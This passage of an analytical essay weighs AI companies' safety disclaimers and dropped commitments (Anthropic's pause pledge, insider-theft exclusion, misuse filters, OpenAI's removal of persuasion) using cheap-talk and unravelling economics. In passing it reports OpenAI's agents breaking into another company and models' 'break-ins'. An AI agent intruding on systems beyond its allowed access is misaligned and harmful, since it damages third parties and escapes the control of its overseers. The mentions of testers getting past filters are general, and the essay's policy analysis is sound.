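Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who could recall only one exception to the rule that AI companies back out of expensive safety promises when it is time to keep them. That is too sweeping, because Anthropic did put its ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025, though it trimmed the security standard first.

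Timing is also weaker evidence than it looks. People examine a rule most closely when they are about to have to follow it, so that is when they discover it is impractical. An honest company would therefore make many of its changes at the last minute too. But it should also sometimes discover that a rule is too lax, and the three changes above all loosened rules. OpenAI did tighten its monitoring in August 2026, but only after its agents had broken into another company.

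### The November statement and Amodei's reply

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement against the company. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) presents the statement as a challenge to the gap between Anthropic's safety branding and its attempt to build AI that improves itself. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The signers included safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible.

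*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' three charges against Anthropic: that it warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The charge about the pause is accurate, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic had good reasons for dropping the commitment. The charge about investors is more useful here because it concerns what the company tells different audiences. Self-improving AI could be both dangerous and profitable, so the two messages don't conflict. They would mislead people only if each audience heard just one of them, and the prospectus contains warnings about the danger.

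Amodei's public answers are a better example of the problem. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the researcher Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) describes a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans. Soares says that Amodei changed the subject. The closest he came to an answer was to call the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". Someone who heard only that would hardly guess that he had once put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10% and 25%.

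Amodei had already answered similar criticism in October. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, had listed nine things that made him doubt what Anthropic stood for. Mowshowitz reproduces the list, which includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, the end of the pause commitment, the misleading letter to Congress and a draft federal bill that would override parts of state law. Calvin also objected that Anthropic's legal compliance framework has no binding rules on models used only inside the company.

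Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer but disadvantaged Anthropic. In the fullest example, which Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*, Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei estimated that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. He also mentioned Anthropic's strict biological filters and its support for SB 53.

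He agreed that Anthropic could have better handled the letter, the bill and a remark about safety "from second place". He said Calvin's complaints about computing power and research were about ordinary business. He defended the separate compliance framework and the changes to the safety policy as necessary for flexibility.

The nine decisions are evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety. They don't answer the complaint about the pause, because a company can make such sacrifices and still let people believe in a promise it is preparing to drop. The appeal to flexibility doesn't show whether a company is honest or evasive, since both kinds of company want flexibility.

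### Why different interests make messages vague

In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an informed person can tell someone else when the speaker faces no penalty for what they say, the listener cannot check it, and the two want different things. Economists call such communication cheap talk.

Suppose a model's danger is a number from 0 to 100, every number is equally likely, and only the company knows the number. A regulator wants to set the level of precautions equal to the danger. The company wants precautions too, but 10 points lower. If the regulator believed exact figures, a company with a danger of 60 would report 50. The regulator would learn to add 10, the company would then report 40, and the figures would soon become meaningless.

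A company can still give the regulator honest information by using vaguer messages. The most informative arrangement has two words, "low" for a danger below 70 and "high" for anything above it. When the regulator hears "low", it sets precautions at 35, the middle of that range. When it hears "high", it sets them at 85. A company whose danger is exactly 70 wants precautions of 60, which is 25 points from either result, so it doesn't mind which word it uses. A company below 70 does better by saying "low", and one above 70 does better by saying "high", so neither has a reason to lie.

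| How much lower the company wants precautions to be | Most messages the regulator can believe |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 5 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1, so the regulator learns nothing |

A vague word can therefore be truthful. In the example with two words, "low" is true whenever it is used, but it covers 70% of the scale. Anthropic's rating of its misalignment risk as "low" may be truthful but vague in the same way. The theory suggests that asking such a company to be more honest would not make its ratings more precise. For that, the regulator would have to bring the company's interests closer to its own or find a way to check the ratings.

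In June 2026, Anthropic published a post arguing that the world would benefit from having an "option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI. News outlets reported that the company was urging a global pause. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* calls the wording deliberately vague. The campaign group can't show that the vagueness was deliberate, but supporters of a pause could read the post as agreement even though it didn't commit Anthropic to anything.

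Several of Crawford and Sobel's assumptions fail for AI companies:

- The company in the model knows exactly how dangerous its product is. Real companies don't, so a vague statement may simply reflect ignorance.
- Talk is free in the model, while investors can sue over a false prospectus and California can fine a developer for a false statement about catastrophic risk.
- There is one listener and one conversation. AI companies speak to investors, regulators, recruits and customers for years, and someone who catches them exaggerating will trust them less next time.

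A company may write a vague disclaimer because it doesn't know the answer, so readers who assume it is hiding something will often be wrong.

### When silence is bad news

In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who can stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers can check any disclosure. They found that such sellers should end up disclosing what they know.

Suppose five companies have tested their misuse filters, and the filters miss 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of dangerous requests. Each company can publish its result or say nothing. At first, the public assumes that a silent company is average, at 3%. The companies at 1% and 2% publish because their results are better than that. The remaining three average 4%, so the company at 3% publishes too. The last two average 4.5%, so the company at 4% publishes. By the end of this process, which economists call unravelling,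 only the worst company is silent, and everyone can infer that its filter is the worst.

Some members of Congress reacted to Anthropic much as the theory predicts. When the company declined to give them information about its models' break-ins, the Office of Rep. Casar called its unwillingness "deeply concerning" and a sign that Anthropic was not taking the incidents seriously enough.

But unravelling depends on the public knowing that the company has a result to publish. If there are also five companies that never tested their filters, and those filters also miss 3% on average, the companies at 1%, 2% and 3% still publish. The seven silent companies then have an average miss rate of about 3.4%, so the companies at 4% and 5% are better off staying silent, because readers cannot tell which of the seven ran a test and withheld a bad result.

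Developers can also have good reasons not to publish. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists unpublished material that Anthropic showed the evaluators, including results from monitoring Anthropic's own research for signs of acceleration. Such results could be useful to competitors whether they were reassuring or alarming, so their absence from the public report is weak evidence either way.

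Readers also have to notice that something is missing. The economist Alan Mathios studied salad dressings in American supermarkets before and after a law made fat labels compulsory. Before the law, low-fat dressings already had labels, but most of the fattiest ones did not. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell once they had to carry labels, so many shoppers had apparently not treated a missing label as a warning. A gap in a 186-page risk report is much harder to spot than a missing label.

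Amodei has acknowledged this problem. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him saying that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". His remedy was to give outside evaluators permanent access to the company, as *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September. An evaluator who knows which tests the company ran can at least tell readers whether a report leaves out a result.

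### Do penalties for false statements encourage vagueness?

Penalties for false statements give companies some reason to be vague, but how much depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a company is considering announcing that its filters block 99.5% of dangerous requests, and there is a 5% chance that a court will later find the figure false and unreasonable. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million, so the expected cost would be $50,000, which is negligible for a large AI company. If the same mistake could lead to a $2 billion shareholder claim, the expected cost would be $100 million. Saying only "We have strong filters" would cost nothing in either case. Securities law therefore gives companies a much stronger reason to be vague than SB 53 does.

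Penalties probably make precise claims rarer but also more trustworthy, because a company that knows its figure is false risks being penalized for publishing it.

Liability for omissions has the opposite effect. It may be why Anthropic kept making its warning to investors about accelerating research more specific, since keeping the vaguer wording once it knew more would have been a legal risk.

Lawmakers could require developers to publish specific figures, such as how often testers get past the filters, while keeping SB 53's exception for honest and reasonable mistakes. Companies could then no longer protect themselves by saying less.

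### Six tests for a disclaimer

These arguments suggest six questions to ask about a disclaimer:

1. Is it specific? A vague limit can stretch later to cover whatever goes wrong.
2. Has the company assigned the excluded risk to someone? A company that takes a risk seriously but cannot handle it has every reason to say who should.
3. Does every audience hear the same thing? If recruits hear a promise and lawyers hear an aspiration, one of them is probably mistaken.
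4. Did it come before the limit became costly? An early disclaimer gives people time to rely on something else.
5. Does it cost the author anything? Evasive companies avoid admissions that lose them customers or trust.
6. Does later conduct match? A company that says it will do its best should then be visibly trying.

The tests are not equally reliable, so adding up the answers would be a mistake. Conduct is the hardest to fake. Timing is weaker evidence because honest companies also revise their rules late. Specificity is weaker too, because a good lawyer can write almost any exclusion in specific terms.

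| Test | OpenAI's removal of persuasion | Anthropic's insider exclusion | End of Anthropic's pause commitment | No guarantee that misuse filters hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Risk assigned to someone | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Same for every audience | No | No | Not before 2026, mostly since | Mostly |
| Before the limit became costly | Only just | No | Only just | Yes |
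| Costs the author something | No | Hardly | Some | Some |
| Later conduct matches | Mixed | Better than the text | Mostly | Mostly |
| Verdict | Mostly evasion | A fair limit, poorly explained | Calibration, after a year of evasion | Calibration |

OpenAI said clearly that it had removed persuasion from its framework, but not which of its criteria persuasion failed. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower. Persuasion had reached medium, so a rise of one level could have blocked a release. OpenAI named other policies that deal with persuasion, but none has a threshold.

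The strongest evidence against reading the disclaimers as honest calibration is that OpenAI's main framework says persuasion does not fit within it, while the document OpenAI wrote for regulators covers harmful manipulation.

Anthropic named exactly which employees its security standard does not have to stop, which is more than most companies do. The company argued in its changelog that theft by these employees added little to the danger. Karnofsky's later account suggests a simpler explanation, because he considers a standard that covered them unrealistic in the time the company had. He recalls that staff differed on whether the standard was meant to stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access to the weights.

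If feasibility was the real obstacle, Anthropic should have written that it could not yet stop its best engineers from stealing a model. The admission would have been embarrassing, but readers would have learned more from it than from an argument that the theft hardly mattered.

Anthropic seems to have done more than its new footnote required. It limited how fast data can leave its systems, which makes a large model slow to copy. Karnofsky thinks the company would probably have met the footnote's lower standard without this limit.

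Since February 2026, Anthropic has openly declined to promise that it would pause development on its own. It lost trust and got bad headlines for admitting this, but it gained the freedom to keep building, which is worth far more. It assigned part of the problem to governments and the rest of the industry, but neither has accepted it.

Anthropic's conduct since then fits the disclaimer, and it has sometimes done more than the policy requires. In November it delayed its next training run and, as Eadicicco reported, paused the general release of new advanced models. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at real cost. A six-week delay, with smaller research continuing, is probably too short to meet that condition.

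Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the company's other offer, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve AI. Häggström compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Over six generations of models, the waits would add up to only 84 days. This is a serious objection to how little Anthropic is doing, but it isn't evidence that the disclaimer was dishonest, because the company had already said it would not promise more. Anthropic was evasive in the year before, when it let people keep believing in the old promise.

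**Misuse filters.** No company can prove that its filters will stop every dangerous request, and none of the frameworks promised this, so no company had to withdraw a promise. Anthropic tells investors that people have got around its safeguards before, and it pays outsiders to find new ways to do so. Constantin reports Amodei saying that Anthropic's biological filters are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point against the company. A company using the disclaimer as an excuse to do little would be unlikely to keep filters that strict.

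Refusing to guarantee a result does not excuse every failure, though. For almost a year, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on a large set of contractors' conversations. The company can promise to check that its filters are running, even though it can't promise that they will catch everything. It could also make the disclaimer more specific by publishing how often testers get past the filters, so that customers and regulators would know how much protection to expect.
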